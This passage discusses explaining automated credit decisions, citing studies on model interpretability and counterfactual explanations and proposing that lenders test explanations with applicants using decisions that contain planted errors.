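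However, people who can read a model don't necessarily notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model with two inputs were better at predicting its outputs. But people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information. A readable model doesn't satisfy the law by itself either, since the Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation.

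Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it or change their situation to get a better result, and that counterfactuals can do this without describing the whole model. An applicant who wants to know whether an income of €2,700 would have been enough doesn't need to know which of several possible circuits produced the refusal. A regulator investigating discrimination needs much more, because a true statement about one applicant's income reveals little about how the model treats other people.

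Rudin's position is stronger for a decision based on a few columns of data. A readable formula may lose little accuracy, and it lets the lender calculate every counterfactual and a court check them. For tasks that need a language model, a partial explanation may be the best available, but a lender should test it on the people who will use it. The lender could show applicants decisions that contain planted errors, such as another person's missed payment, and count how many errors they find with and without the explanation. The test should also include correct refusals, to check that the explanation doesn't lead people to contest those.
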